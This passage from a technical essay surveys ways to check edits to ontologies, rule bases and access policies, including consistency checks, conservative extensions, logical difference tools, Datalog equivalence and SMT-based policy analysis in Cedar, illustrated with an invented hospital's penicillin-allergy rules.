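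The checks that needed the least computation were also the most useful. They look for disconnected parts of the rule base, such as a condition that no input or rule can satisfy or a conclusion that nothing uses, and their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. Tracing every chain of rules takes much more computation in theory, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the chains. In practice, most chains were short, and the whole analysis took anything from seconds for DISPLAN to hours for DMS1.

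These results do not show how many errors COVER missed. Preece describes a University of Minnesota experiment that measured this for a simpler checker. The researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. The checker found 38% of the faults from the specification stage, 27% of those from the design stage and 19% from the implementation stage. Two kinds of manual testing found between 54% and 92%, depending on the method and the stage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checker, because it only compared pairs of rules and the system was small enough to test exhaustively. Still, a catch rate of 19% to 38% is a good reason not to rely on such a checker alone.

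### Ontologies written by language models

Language models can now draft ontologies faster than people can review them, and developers have turned to reasoners to help check the drafts. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents OaK, a system in which a language model drafts a schema for a task such as planning a trip. The schema lists the kinds of things involved, their properties and the relations between them. OaK translates the schema into OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, and checks it with the reasoner HermiT. If HermiT finds a fault, the model must revise the draft.

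The paper lists five kinds of check:

- Disjointness: classes that should be separate do not overlap. A schema should not imply that every restaurant is a city.
- Restrictions: limits on numbers and relations do not conflict. A trip cannot have at least one day and also have none.
- Properties: the declared features of relations, such as being symmetric or transitive, are compatible with one another and with the other axioms.
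- Global consistency: the schema as a whole has a model.
- Unsatisfiable classes: every class could have a member.

The reasoner checks separately only for global consistency and unsatisfiable classes, which correspond to consistency and coherence. The other three are common reasons for failing these checks. HermiT can detect an error when something is classified as both a restaurant and a city only if the schema contains an axiom that nothing is both.

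In one early round, the model's description of a hotel included the price and room type but not the minimum number of nights or the maximum number of guests. HermiT would not reject this description, because leaving out a property doesn't create a contradiction. An agent using the schema could then choose a cheap hotel that was too small for the party. A second language model, which reviewed the agent's travel plans and their scores, proposed the missing properties. Plans still failed until OaK also changed the hotel search function, which had not been using the new information.

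Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, tested language models on two large medical ontologies, the Disease Ontology and Uberon, which covers anatomy. A model wrote a definition for a term and then extracted axioms from it, for example that one structure is part of another. A program checked whether the ontology contained the things and relations mentioned in the axioms. If it did, the program merged the axioms into the ontology and used a reasoner to check whether the term could still have members.

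The reasoner found no inconsistencies in the drafts for the Disease Ontology. Feng and colleagues connect this to how little the ontology rules out. In its 2023 release, only 26 of 11,454 active terms appeared in strong constraints such as disjointness axioms. Uberon has many more such terms. On a set of 973 of them, the reasoner rejected between 0.4% and 3% of the drafts that reached it, depending on the model.

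The clean result for the Disease Ontology doesn't mean that the drafts were good. In the test on terms from 2024, 67% of the first drafts by one model, Qwen2.5-14B without extra training, failed the earlier check because the program could not match their contents to the ontology. After up to five retries, 38% still failed and so never reached the reasoner. Extra training on existing definitions brought the failures on this test close to zero, but this improved the drafts' vocabulary, and the reasoner would have reported no contradictions with or without the training.

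### Consistent but damaged

Consistency checks can miss harmful deletions. In a monotonic logic, every model of the original ontology is still a model after someone deletes an axiom. If the approved version was consistent and coherent, any version made purely by deleting axioms will be too. Even an empty rule base is consistent, although it has no rule against giving penicillin to allergic patients.

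Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" (change 4) therefore passes both checks. Adding "Every drug is a penicillin" (change 3) also passes both, since nothing in the hospital's ontology rules out erythromycin being a penicillin.

A checker for the four anomalies does better on this small example. Suppose the hospital treats its axioms as rules and gives the checker a current list of item codes as inputs, "block" as the only output, and "food and drug" as an impossible combination.

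| Change | Consistent before any order | Coherent | New anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines reordered | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2. "Amoxicillin is a food" added | Yes | No | Ambivalence: amoxicillin is both a food and a drug |
| 3. "Every drug is a penicillin" added | Yes | Yes | Circularity: penicillins are drugs and drugs are penicillins |
| 4. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" deleted | Yes | Yes | Deficiency: no rule uses amoxicillin |
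| 5. New code for amoxicillin | Yes | Yes | Deficiency: no rule uses the new code |
| 6. "Block" replaced with "warn" | Yes | Yes | Redundancy: "warn" is not a listed output |

These warnings depend partly on luck. If a rule about doses also mentioned amoxicillin, the deletion would leave no unused input. If someone added "Erythromycin is a penicillin" instead of "Every drug is a penicillin", allergic patients would still lose erythromycin, but there would be no loop to detect. A real pharmacy also stocks thousands of items that no allergy rule needs to mention, so a reviewer could easily miss a warning about a new amoxicillin code among warnings about bandages.

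The checker would also flag two lines in the approved version, "Penicillins are drugs" and "Erythromycin is a drug". Neither ever leads to a blocked order, so both are redundant by the hospital's list of outputs. But "Penicillins are drugs" is one of the four axioms needed to detect change 2. If the hospital deleted it to tidy up, a later edit that filed amoxicillin under Food would pass the coherence check.

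### Adding axioms that rule things out

Making the ontology stricter can expose more harmful changes, because a reasoner can only find contradictions where somebody has ruled something out. If the hospital adds "Nothing is both erythromycin and a penicillin", then "Every drug is a penicillin" leaves the erythromycin class with no possible members, and the coherence check detects this. The contrast between Uberon and the Disease Ontology suggests that the same approach works on a larger scale.

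However, someone has to write these axioms, and a hundred drug families make 4,950 pairs. OWL can declare a whole list of classes separate in one statement, but a pharmacist still has to confirm that no item belongs to two of them. Some items do, such as glucose, which is both a food and a drug that hospitals give by drip. The invented hospital's axiom about foods and drugs would therefore eventually cause a false alarm, and the right repair would be to weaken the axiom. Contradictions can also reflect real disagreement between specialists. Preece argues in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that an organisation may not want to remove those, since differing opinions are often useful.

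Stricter ontologies can also take more computing power. Simple disjointness axioms take little computation, but constraints that use "or", "not" or exact numbers need a more powerful reasoner. Feng and colleagues wanted to use HermiT, but it did not finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory and a method that examined only part of the ontology at a time. They switched to ELK, which uses the less expressive logic EL and may have missed contradictions that HermiT would have found. HermiT is practical for OaK's schemas because they are far smaller.

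Disjointness axioms are worth having if a hospital has the resources to add them, because they turn some false additions into contradictions that a machine can find overnight. They don't protect against deletions. An editor could delete the axiom "Nothing is both erythromycin and a penicillin" and then add "Every drug is a penicillin" without failing any check. Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" will never create a contradiction, however many axioms the hospital adds. To catch that edit, a reviewer has to check which conclusions the system no longer draws.

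## Unchanged conclusions: comparing what two versions entail

Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" leaves the invented hospital with a consistent rule base that no longer blocks amoxicillin. A reviewer could discover this by comparing what the old and new versions entail. If both give the same answer to every question relevant to ordering, the edit has no effect on orders, even if the two files look very different.

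It is impossible to list everything an ontology entails, because even a tiny ontology can entail infinitely many statements. For example, if amoxicillin is a penicillin, then anything that contains amoxicillin contains a penicillin, anything that contains something containing amoxicillin contains something containing a penicillin, and so on. Logicians have therefore looked for tests that do not need the full list.

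### Additions that leave old conclusions alone

Suppose someone adds a set of axioms N to an ontology O. The enlarged ontology O ∪ N is a conservative extension of O if it entails nothing new in O's vocabulary. In symbols, for all class descriptions C and D that use only names from O:

if O ∪ N ⊨ C ⊑ D, then O ⊨ C ⊑ D

The sign ⊨ means "entails". A class description can be a single name, such as Drug, or a combination, such as "drug that is not a penicillin". Adding axioms to an ontology never removes an entailment, so there is no need to check additions for lost conclusions.

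The restriction to the old vocabulary lets an ontology grow. If the hospital adds "Azithromycin is a drug", the new version entails something the old one did not, but that conclusion is about azithromycin, a name the old version did not contain. Every question that uses only the old names still gets the same answer.

New names can also hide a change in what the ontology entails about old ones. Erythromycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called macrolides. Suppose an editor adds "Erythromycin is a macrolide", which is true, and "Macrolides are penicillins", which is false. Neither axiom connects two of the hospital's original names, because "macrolide" is new. Together they entail that erythromycin is a penicillin, so the extension is not conservative, and patients allergic to penicillin can no longer get erythromycin.

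Ghilardi and colleagues give an equivalent definition that is easier to explain to a user. An extension is conservative if every description in the old vocabulary that could have a member before can still have one afterwards. A description that can no longer have a member is called a witness concept. In the macrolide example, "erythromycin that is not a penicillin" is a witness concept, because the old axioms allowed such an item and the new ones rule it out.

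### A web service that needs a user ID

Ghilardi and colleagues illustrate the test with an ontology of web services, which a developer extends twice:

- Original: every web service has a provider, an input and an output.
- First extension: every MyWebService is a web service that has an integer and an array among its inputs. No integer is an array.
- Second extension: every MyWebService also has a user ID among its inputs. No user ID is an integer or an array.

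The first extension is conservative. Any situation that the original axiom allows is still allowed if the three new classes (integers, arrays and MyWebService) are empty, because the new axioms only restrict members of those classes. Leaving them empty changes nothing about the old names, so any description in the old vocabulary that could have a member still can. A program that uses only the old names can therefore switch to the extended ontology safely.

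For the second extension, the old vocabulary includes MyWebService, Integer and Array. The witness concept is a MyWebService whose inputs are all integers or arrays:

MyWebService ⊓ ∀input.(Integer ⊔ Array)

Here ⊔ means "or", and ∀input restricts every input. Before the second extension, a service with one integer, one array and no other inputs fitted this description. Afterwards, every MyWebService must also have a user ID as an input, which is neither an integer nor an array, so nothing can fit the description.

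The checks for contradictions would not have found this. MyWebService can still have members, so the ontology is coherent, and none of the old classes has moved in the hierarchy. But a program that sends the service only an integer and an array may stop working. The developer may have wanted to require a user ID, and Ghilardi and colleagues leave that decision to her. She can use the witness concept to identify which assumption to look for in the programs that use the ontology.

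### Conclusions gained and conclusions lost

Adding "Every drug is a penicillin" (change 3) introduces no new names, so Ghilardi and colleagues' test only requires an ordinary reasoner to check whether the old ontology already entailed the added axiom. It did not, so the extension is not conservative, and "drug that is not a penicillin" is a witness concept. A pharmacist told that the new version rules out such drugs will probably see the mistake at once.

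Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" (change 4) needs a different comparison, because the new version is not an extension of the old one. The logical difference covers both cases. Jung and colleagues define the difference from O₁ to O₂ in a vocabulary Σ as the set of statements that use only names from Σ and follow from O₁ but not from O₂:

diff(O₁, O₂, Σ) = {α in Σ : O₁ ⊨ α and O₂ ⊭ α}

The difference from the new version to the old one contains the conclusions that the edit added, and the difference in the other direction contains those it removed. A reviewer who computes only the first will find nothing wrong with change 4, since a deletion adds no conclusions. The second difference contains "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", "Amoxicillin is a drug" and "Nothing is both amoxicillin and a food". The last two depended on the deleted line, although it mentions neither drugs nor foods.

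The ordering system draws conclusions about particular orders, so a reviewer also needs to compare what the two versions conclude from the same data. Konev and colleagues call the differences between these conclusions the instance difference. Each entry pairs some data with a conclusion that only one version draws from them. For change 4, the data could be that item 17 is a pack of amoxicillin ordered for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The lost conclusion is that the system should block item 17. The following results extend the idea to the hospital's blocking rule.

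| Change | Conclusions gained | Conclusions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines reordered | None | None |
| 2. "Amoxicillin is a food" added | Amoxicillin is a food, and no amoxicillin can exist | None |
| 3. "Every drug is a penicillin" added | Erythromycin is a penicillin; block it for allergic patients | None |
| 4. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" deleted | None | Amoxicillin is a penicillin and a drug; block it for allergic patients |
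| 5. New code for amoxicillin | None | None |
| 6. "Block" replaced with "warn" | Warn about penicillins for allergic patients | Block penicillins for allergic patients |

This is the first check that passes the harmless reordering and also reports every harmful edit to the five lines. It misses the new amoxicillin code because the two rule bases it compares are identical. A tester could expose the problem by entering a real order for the same drug before and after the update and comparing how the whole ordering system responds.

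### What the comparison costs

Comparing two versions usually takes much more computation than checking whether a single axiom follows. The table gives worst cases.

| Language | Checking one axiom | Comparing two versions |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted terminologies that Konev and colleagues treat | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| EL | Polynomial | Exponential |
| ALC | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
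| ALC with names for individual things | Exponential | At least triply exponential |
| ALC with individual names, inverse relations and number limits | Possible, but expensive | Undecidable |

For an input of size n = 10, the exponential 2ⁿ is 1,024, while the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2ⁿ has more than 300 digits. Ghilardi and colleagues proved the result for ALC, and *Deciding inseparability and conservative extensions in the description logic* (2009) proved the result for EL. The triply exponential bound comes from Jung and colleagues' survey.

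Ghilardi and colleagues' result is less discouraging for small edits. Their method's running time is doubly exponential in the size of the added axioms but only singly exponential in the size of the old ontology. Checking a few axioms added to a large ontology may therefore take little more time than ordinary reasoning. But if the owner wants to protect only part of the old vocabulary, checking even one added axiom can take doubly exponential time. A witness concept can also be far too long for anyone to read.

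Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every pair of versions, however long it runs. Lutz, Walther and Wolter proved in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* that the problem is undecidable for the last language in the table. That language is part of OWL DL, a version of the web's standard ontology language, so the result applies to OWL DL too.

In practice, people who use OWL compare fewer entailments. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) links an ontology about the origins of data to a general-purpose one. Because the full test is undecidable, the paper compares only the entailed relations between named classes before and after joining the two ontologies. Any ordinary reasoner can make this comparison. The comparison would detect that erythromycin was now classified as a penicillin, but would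 miss that MyWebService now requires a user ID.

### How CEX2 summarises an infinite difference

Konev and colleagues instead restricted the language to EL with a few additions, such as statements that one relation is a special case of another. Their polynomial-time methods apply to terminologies in this language in which each class name has at most one axiom or definition of its own. Their tool, CEX2, also requires the terminology to be acyclic, meaning that no class depends on itself, directly or through other classes.

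CEX2 could not process the rule "Nothing is both a food and a drug" from the five-line hospital example, because its input language cannot express exclusions. "Every drug is a penicillin" would also be a problem, because it creates a loop with "Penicillins are drugs".

If two versions differ at all, they usually differ on infinitely many statements. CEX2 reduces these to a list of names. Konev and colleagues proved that whenever the difference contains a statement "every C is a D", it also contains a simpler one, built from parts of the first, in which one side is a single class name. The tool therefore only needs to find each name A for which one of two things has happened:

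- The first version entails some statement "every A is a …" that the second does not. A is then affected on the left.
- The first version entails some statement "every … is an A" that the second does not. A is then affected on the right.

A similar result covers relation names. The vocabulary limits the length of the list, which is empty exactly when there is no difference. In the hospital example, comparing the old version with the one that lacks "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" would list Amoxicillin on the left and Penicillin and Drug on the right.

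A name alone does not show a reviewer what changed, so CEX2 can also give an example statement for each name. In theory, even the shortest example can be exponentially long, but in practice most are short. *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, by Konev, Ludwig and Wolter, reports 687,813 examples computed with a later version of the tool. They contained six names on average, and the longest had 98.

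### Two versions of SNOMED CT

Konev and colleagues used CEX2 to compare the January and July 2009 versions of SNOMED CT, which had 310,013 and 307,693 class names. They ran it on 159 subsets of the vocabulary, each used in the UK for a particular purpose, such as recording diagnoses. For 118 subsets, the July version had gained no conclusions. The table shows four of the other 41. The numbers in brackets show how many of the affected names a simple comparison of class hierarchies would have found.

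| Subset | Class names | Affected on the left | Affected on the right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 168,383 | 31,228 (20,063) | 11,824 (2,497) | 26 minutes |
| Diagnosis | 75,879 | 12,409 (5,406) | 7,410 (881) | 14 minutes |
| Manumat | 90,503 | 22 (0) | 2 (0) | 6 minutes |
| Specimen Material Type | 8,830 | 46 (10) | 10 (8) | 6 minutes |

The hierarchy comparison missed more than half of the left-hand changes for diagnoses and nearly nine-tenths of the right-hand ones. This weakness is serious because many owners of OWL ontologies have to fall back on this method. A subset's size is a poor guide to how much has changed, since Manumat is larger than Diagnosis but has only 24 entries in its list.

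The times are for an ordinary desktop computer with 3 gigabytes of memory. They fall sharply if another program first extracts a module, a part of the ontology that gives the same answers about the chosen names as the whole. With modules, the specimen subset took 16 seconds. Polynomial-time methods can still be slow. A more straightforward one needed over five hours to find only the right-hand changes in that subset, even with modules, and ran out of memory on eight of the 41.

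One of the affected names in the specimen subset was VenipunctureForBloodTest, the drawing of blood from a vein for a test. In the July version, this procedure has an evaluation procedure as its focus, which did not follow from the January version. The derivation runs through three axioms:

1. A venipuncture for a blood test has a blood test as its focus.
2. A blood test is a laboratory test.
3. A laboratory test is a laboratory procedure and an evaluation procedure.

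The first two axioms are the same in both versions. In January, the third classified a laboratory test only as a laboratory procedure. None of the changed axioms mentions venipuncture, so a reviewer who read only those containing that term would have missed the edit. CEX2 does not trace such derivations, but other programs can find a minimal set of axioms that entails a given statement.

These runs checked only for gained conclusions. Finding lost ones requires running the tool again with the versions swapped. A hospital worried about edits like change 4 would need that second run most. SNOMED CT had shrunk by 2,320 class names between January and July.

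### Seven years of the NCI Thesaurus

The US National Cancer Institute publishes its thesaurus of cancer terms as an ontology and often releases new versions. Konev and colleagues compared 71 consecutive versions from 2003 to 2010, again looking for gained conclusions. They first removed the axioms that used constructs CEX2 doesn't support, typically 5% to 8% of the axioms in a version, so the tool couldn't detect changes to them. Each comparison then took two to three minutes on average.

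Most updates affected few names on the right, but the number affected on the left sometimes rose sharply. Between versions 05.01d and 05.03d, 33,487 of the 38,020 shared class names were affected. Konev and colleagues attribute most of these peaks to changes in a few very general classes, whose subclasses inherit whatever the editors add. The number of edits alone does not explain the peaks, since version 04.12g gained about as many new non-redundant axioms as version 05.03d without a peak.

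Many edits also have no logical effect. Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler (2011) collected 88 versions of the thesaurus, compared each with the next, and found a substantial number of changes that did not alter what the ontology entailed. A reviewer who can identify these edits can concentrate on the others.

Keeping the constructs that Konev and colleagues removed creates a new difficulty. Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler show in *Concept-Based Semantic Difference in Expressive Description Logics* that once the questions can include "not" and "or", any edit with a logical effect counts as a change to every name in the ontology. Suppose the hospital's ontology also has a class of bandages and someone adds "Every drug is a penicillin". It now follows that every bandage is either a penicillin or not a drug. This conclusion about bandages is new but useless. A similar conclusion follows for every other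 class, so the list of affected names includes the whole vocabulary.

Their remedy is to set aside statements that are true of everything and to separate direct from indirect changes. A class changes indirectly if it only inherits the change from another class. If an editor files Penicillin under a new class, Penicillin changes directly and its subclass Amoxicillin changes indirectly. A reviewer can then start with the direct changes.

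Since the full comparison is undecidable in OWL 2, Gonçalves and colleagues test a limited set of statements. One version of their method uses only class descriptions that already appear in one of the two ontologies. Another, called Grammar diff, also combines these descriptions with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "only". Grammar diff found significantly more changes in the thesaurus than the other methods, and far more than the institute recorded in its change logs, which were therefore an incomplete account of the edits' effects. In an earlier study of a different tool, however, users complained that the larger approximations showed them too much information.

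### The choice of questions

Whether two versions have the same entailments always depends on which questions are asked. In a university ontology that Lutz and colleagues use as an example, every introductory lecture in theoretical computer science has at least one subject. Someone then adds that every such lecture covers automata theory and complexity theory, and that these are different subjects, so each lecture must have at least two. Questions that use only the old names get the same answers from both versions unless the query language can count. With counting, "introductory lecture with at most one subject" is a witness concept, because such a lecture is possible in the original version but not in the new one. Whether this difference matters depends on whether some program counts the subjects.

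Questions about data can also reveal differences that questions about classes do not. Suppose one version of an ontology states that the medicine co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, and the other doesn't. A reviewer compares them using only the names Co-amoxiclav and Amoxicillin, without the relation "contains". No statement of the form "every … is a …" separates the versions, and no recorded item changes class. But if the data include a pack of co-amoxiclav, the answer to "Is there any amoxicillin?" is yes only under the first version. Database users call this kind of question a conjunctive query, which asks whether things exist that meet several conditions at once, even if the data don't name them.

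Konev, Ludwig and Wolter measured how often this happens in the NCI Thesaurus. Allowing conjunctive queries made no difference for most consecutive versions, but it revealed extra changes in six comparisons. For two versions from December 2003, the number of names affected on the left rose from 289 to 1,747, and the running time rose from 15 seconds to 178. On SNOMED CT, conjunctive queries revealed nothing new. The shorter list is enough for a program that only looks up whether one class lies inside another, but other applications may need the longer one.

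A stricter test, which avoids choosing a language of questions, requires that every model of the old ontology can become a model of the new one by reinterpreting only the new names. In an example adapted from Lutz and colleagues, an old ontology states that everyone has a mentor and a deputy, and a new axiom adds that everyone has a mentor on team A and a deputy who is not on team A. The old ontology allows a company of one person who is her own mentor and deputy. The new one does not, because she would have to be both on the team and off it. The ordinary test finds no difference between the ontologies, because ALC cannot express that the mentor and the deputy are the same person. The stricter test does find the difference, but it is undecidable even for ALC.

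Two versions that give the same answers today can also give different answers after the same edit is made to both. This medical example has the same structure as one from Konev and colleagues. Both versions state that co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin. The first defines a penicillin product as anything that contains a penicillin. The second states only that every penicillin product contains a penicillin. As long as neither includes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", they give the same answers about co-amoxiclav, amoxicillin, penicillins and penicillin products. Once somebody adds that line to both, only the first entails that co-amoxiclav is a penicillin product. An owner who had found no difference between the versions and replaced the first with the second would therefore miss this conclusion after making a correct edit.

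### Rule programs

Similar questions arise for rules. Datalog is a simple rule language in which a program derives new facts from stored ones. Two Datalog programs are equivalent if they derive the same answers from every possible set of stored facts. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that no algorithm can decide equivalence in general when programs allow recursion, meaning that rules can refer back to their own conclusions.

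Consider two ways of working out what a medicine contains.

| Version A | Version B |
|---|---|
| If x lists y as an ingredient, x contains y. | If x lists y as an ingredient, x contains y. |
| If x contains y and y contains z, x contains z. | If x lists y as an ingredient and y contains z, x contains z. |

If the pharmacy stores only ingredient lists, the two versions always produce the same conclusions. Version A can join any two links in the chain, and version B adds one ingredient at a time, but both eventually cover the whole chain. A person can prove this equivalence for a small example, but no program can prove equivalence for every pair of equivalent versions.

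Yehoshua Sagiv showed in the same period that a stricter notion, uniform equivalence, is decidable. Two programs are uniformly equivalent if they agree even when the stored facts include conclusions that the rules would normally derive, such as "this tablet contains these granules". To test this, a checker takes each rule of one version, creates facts that satisfy its conditions, and checks whether the other version derives the rule's conclusion from them. It then repeats the test with the versions swapped.

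For the second rule of version A, the invented facts are that a tablet contains granules and the granules contain amoxicillin. Version A concludes that the tablet contains amoxicillin. Version B does not, because the invented facts include no ingredient list, so the versions are not uniformly equivalent. Passing this test proves that two versions are also equivalent in the ordinary sense, but a failure may be a false alarm. The pharmacy's failure is a false alarm now, but it would become a real difference if a supplier started sending "contains" facts directly.

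When rules can have exceptions, adding a rule can undo old conclusions. Suppose the hospital changes its rule to block penicillins for allergic patients "unless an allergist has cleared the patient". If the rule base has no way to conclude that anyone has been cleared, the new rule blocks the same orders as the old one. But if someone then adds a rule that treats patients as cleared if they have taken amoxicillin without a reaction, penicillin orders for those patients are no longer blocked, even though nothing was deleted. A reviewer who compares rule bases with exceptions therefore has to check for lost conclusions after every edit, not only after deletions.

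### Change-impact analysis of access policies

Access policies are easier to compare than recursive programs, because a decision usually depends on a fixed set of facts about one request. Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues relied on this in Margrave, a tool they presented in 2005 in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision such as "permit" or "deny". To compare two policies, it merges their diagrams into one, where each path ends in both the old decision and the new one.

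The hospital's rule would give a very small diagram, which tests whether the patient is allergic to penicillin and then whether the item is a penicillin. After the switch from "block" to "warn", the path where both answers are yes ends in "block before, warn now", and every other path ends in "allow before, allow now". A reviewer can see the whole effect of the edit in one line. The method doesn't require a specification of what the policy should achieve, so it is useful to owners who have never written one.

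Newer tools usually search with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The open-source analysis tools for Cedar that AWS released in 2025 translate two sets of policies into formulas and use a solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other denies. For each type of request, they report whether the new policies are equivalent to the old ones, more permissive, less permissive, or more permissive in some cases and less in others. For the bulk-discount policy described earlier, a counterexample would be the order for 73 limited-edition items. The same comparison can check an edit to the Cedar policies that limit an AI agent's tools.

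AWS also offers a one-sided check for the older policy language that controls access to its cloud services. The check rejects any edit that grants access the old policy did not. This suits a company that worries more about leaks than about locking out legitimate users. A hospital with a similar check, rejecting only edits that let more orders through, would stop changes 4 and 6 but accept "Every drug is a penicillin", which withholds treatment by blocking more orders.

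### Differences that people want

Comparing conclusions treats the old version as the standard, so the comparison flags an error that has been corrected but not one left in place. The switch from "block" to "warn" changes the system's response to every penicillin order for an allergic patient. The people who made the switch intended this, so they learn nothing new from a report that the two versions differ.

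Ghilardi and colleagues suggest dealing with this by protecting only part of the vocabulary. An owner can require that a core of general terms keep exactly the same conclusions and let the rest change. The hospital could protect its classification of drugs and leave the blocking rule open to revision. Adding "Every drug is a penicillin" would then fail the check and the new guideline would pass, but an edit that deleted the blocking rule would also pass.

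A more careful reviewer would write down the expected difference before running the comparison. For change 6, the system should warn about every order it used to block and treat every other order as before. If the report also shows that the system now allows amoxicillin without a warning, somebody has deleted "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" in the same edit.

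## Stated requirements: proofs and test cases

By comparing two versions, the invented hospital can see what an edit changed, but a pharmacist still has to judge each difference. The hospital can make some of these judgments in advance by writing down requirements that every version must meet, such as the earlier requirement that the system block every penicillin order for an allergic patient. A reviewer checks only the new version against these requirements, so the check can also expose errors that were already in the old version. The reviewer can try to prove that a requirement holds for every possible order, or can test particular orders and look at the system's decisions.

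### Searching for a violation

To prove that a rule base meets a requirement, a program searches for a case that violates it and establishes that there is none:

1. It translates the rules and axioms into a logical formula.
2. It adds the negation of the requirement, which describes a violation.
3. It asks a solver for a case that makes both true.

If the solver finds such a case, the reviewer has a counterexample, a specific order that the system would handle wrongly. If no such case exists, the requirement holds for every case the formula can describe.

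At the hospital, four yes-or-no values are enough to describe an order for this purpose:

- A: the item is amoxicillin.
- P: the item counts as a penicillin.
- L: the patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy.
- B: the system blocks the order.

"Amoxicillin is a penicillin" becomes A → P, and the blocking rule becomes L ∧ P → B. Suppose the system must block every amoxicillin order for an allergic patient, or L ∧ A → B. The negation of this requirement is L ∧ A ∧ ¬B, an amoxicillin order for an allergic patient that goes through. To satisfy it, the solver must make L and A true and B false. But A → P forces P to be true, and then L ∧ P → B forces B to be true. No assignment satisfies the negation, so the requirement holds.

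A program could also have tried all 16 combinations of these values. That is impossible for rules about amounts of money, file names or group membership, which have too many possible values. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can reason about such values without listing them. For instance, it can determine that no amount is both below 100 and above 500.

The translation also has to include the system's default. Suppose a second requirement is that the system fill every erythromycin order for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Given only the five lines, a solver would report a violation in which an erythromycin item is also a penicillin, although the real system would fill that order. To avoid this false alarm, the translation must add that an item counts as a penicillin only if some line makes it one, and that the system blocks an order only if a rule requires it.

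### Requirements that an edit can redefine

If someone deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" (change 4), nothing forces P to be true for amoxicillin, so the solver returns an order in which L and A are true and P and B are false. The requirement about amoxicillin fails, and the counterexample is an order that could hurt a patient.

Amoxicillin no longer counts as a penicillin, so letting an order for it through does not violate the requirement to block every penicillin order for an allergic patient. Because this requirement only repeats the blocking rule, checking it would detect an edit to the rule itself, such as the switch from "block" to "warn", but not an edit that changes which drugs the rule covers.

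A requirement offers little protection if an edit can redefine the names it uses. The hospital could instead have a pharmacist keep a separate list of the drug codes for penicillins, and require the system to block every code on it. Someone who wanted to let amoxicillin through would then have to change the list too, and the hospital could have a different person sign changes to it. The pharmacist would have to keep the list current. If the ordering system starts recording amoxicillin under a new code (change 5) and the list has only the old one, the requirement still holds even if the system lets amoxicillin through.

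If someone correctly adds "Ampicillin is a penicillin", the broader requirement about penicillins covers ampicillin immediately, while the list doesn't until the pharmacist updates it. It makes sense to keep both.

### Vacuous truth

In logic, "every X is Y" is true if there are no Xs. Once "Amoxicillin is a food" is added (change 2), the axioms imply that no amoxicillin can exist, so the solver can't find any amoxicillin order, including one that the system wrongly fills. The requirement to block such orders therefore holds vacuously, and a program that reports only "proved" or "failed" would report "proved".

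To detect this, a program runs the search again without the condition on the outcome. For the amoxicillin requirement, it looks for any amoxicillin order for an allergic patient, whatever the system does with it. If it finds none, the proof doesn't establish anything about real orders.

This table gives the results of both searches for three requirements, all about patients with a penicillin allergy.

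| Change | Block every penicillin order | Block every amoxicillin order | Fill every erythromycin order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines reordered | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2. "Amoxicillin is a food" added | Holds vacuously | Holds vacuously | Holds |
| 3. "Every drug is a penicillin" added | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 4. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" deleted | Holds vacuously | Fails | Holds |
| 5. New code for amoxicillin | Holds | Holds | Holds |
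| 6. "Block" replaced with "warn" | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The second search flags change 4 only because amoxicillin was the hospital's only penicillin. If the ontology also contained ampicillin, the search would find an ampicillin order and raise no alarm. A hospital also needs requirements about what the system must allow, because a system that refused every order would satisfy the first two requirements.

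Access policies can be vacuous in the same way. In an example from AWS, a policy for an AI agent is supposed to permit refunds of up to $1,000 for gold and platinum customers. Its condition mistakenly uses "and" instead of "or", so the policy applies only to customers in both tiers at once, which is impossible. A requirement that no refund exceed $1,000 would hold, because the policy permits no refunds. Cedar's command-line tool can check whether a policy matches no requests and whether a set of policies denies every request.

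The second check is necessary because one rule can cancel another. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule matches many requests, but in Cedar a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the first rule has no effect.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the translation, the solver and the description of the inputs. Cedar's developers have put a lot of work into all three.

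Translation errors tend to occur in unusual cases, where they are easy to miss. Suppose a Cedar rule refers to information that a request lacks. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the system ignores a rule that produces an error, so a forbid rule that fails in this way forbids nothing. A translation that treated the error as a refusal could produce a false proof that the system denies requests it actually allows. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, represent errors with a special value that propagates through the formula.

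In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the translation matches Cedar's rules for evaluating policies. The proofs caught subtle bugs during development, including some in error handling. They took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the programs. The proofs do not cover the solver, which Torlak lists as trusted. They also do not directly cover the software that customers use, because developers rewrote the analyses in Rust, a faster language. The developers run both versions on random inputs every day to look for disagreements. Similar tests of Cedar's main engine had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

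The description of the inputs can be too broad or too narrow. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but never in a circle. If the formula omits this restriction, the solver may report a violation in which two teams belong to each other. Stating the restriction for all teams would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues state it only for the teams and other items that the policies mention. They proved that this prevents such false alarms.

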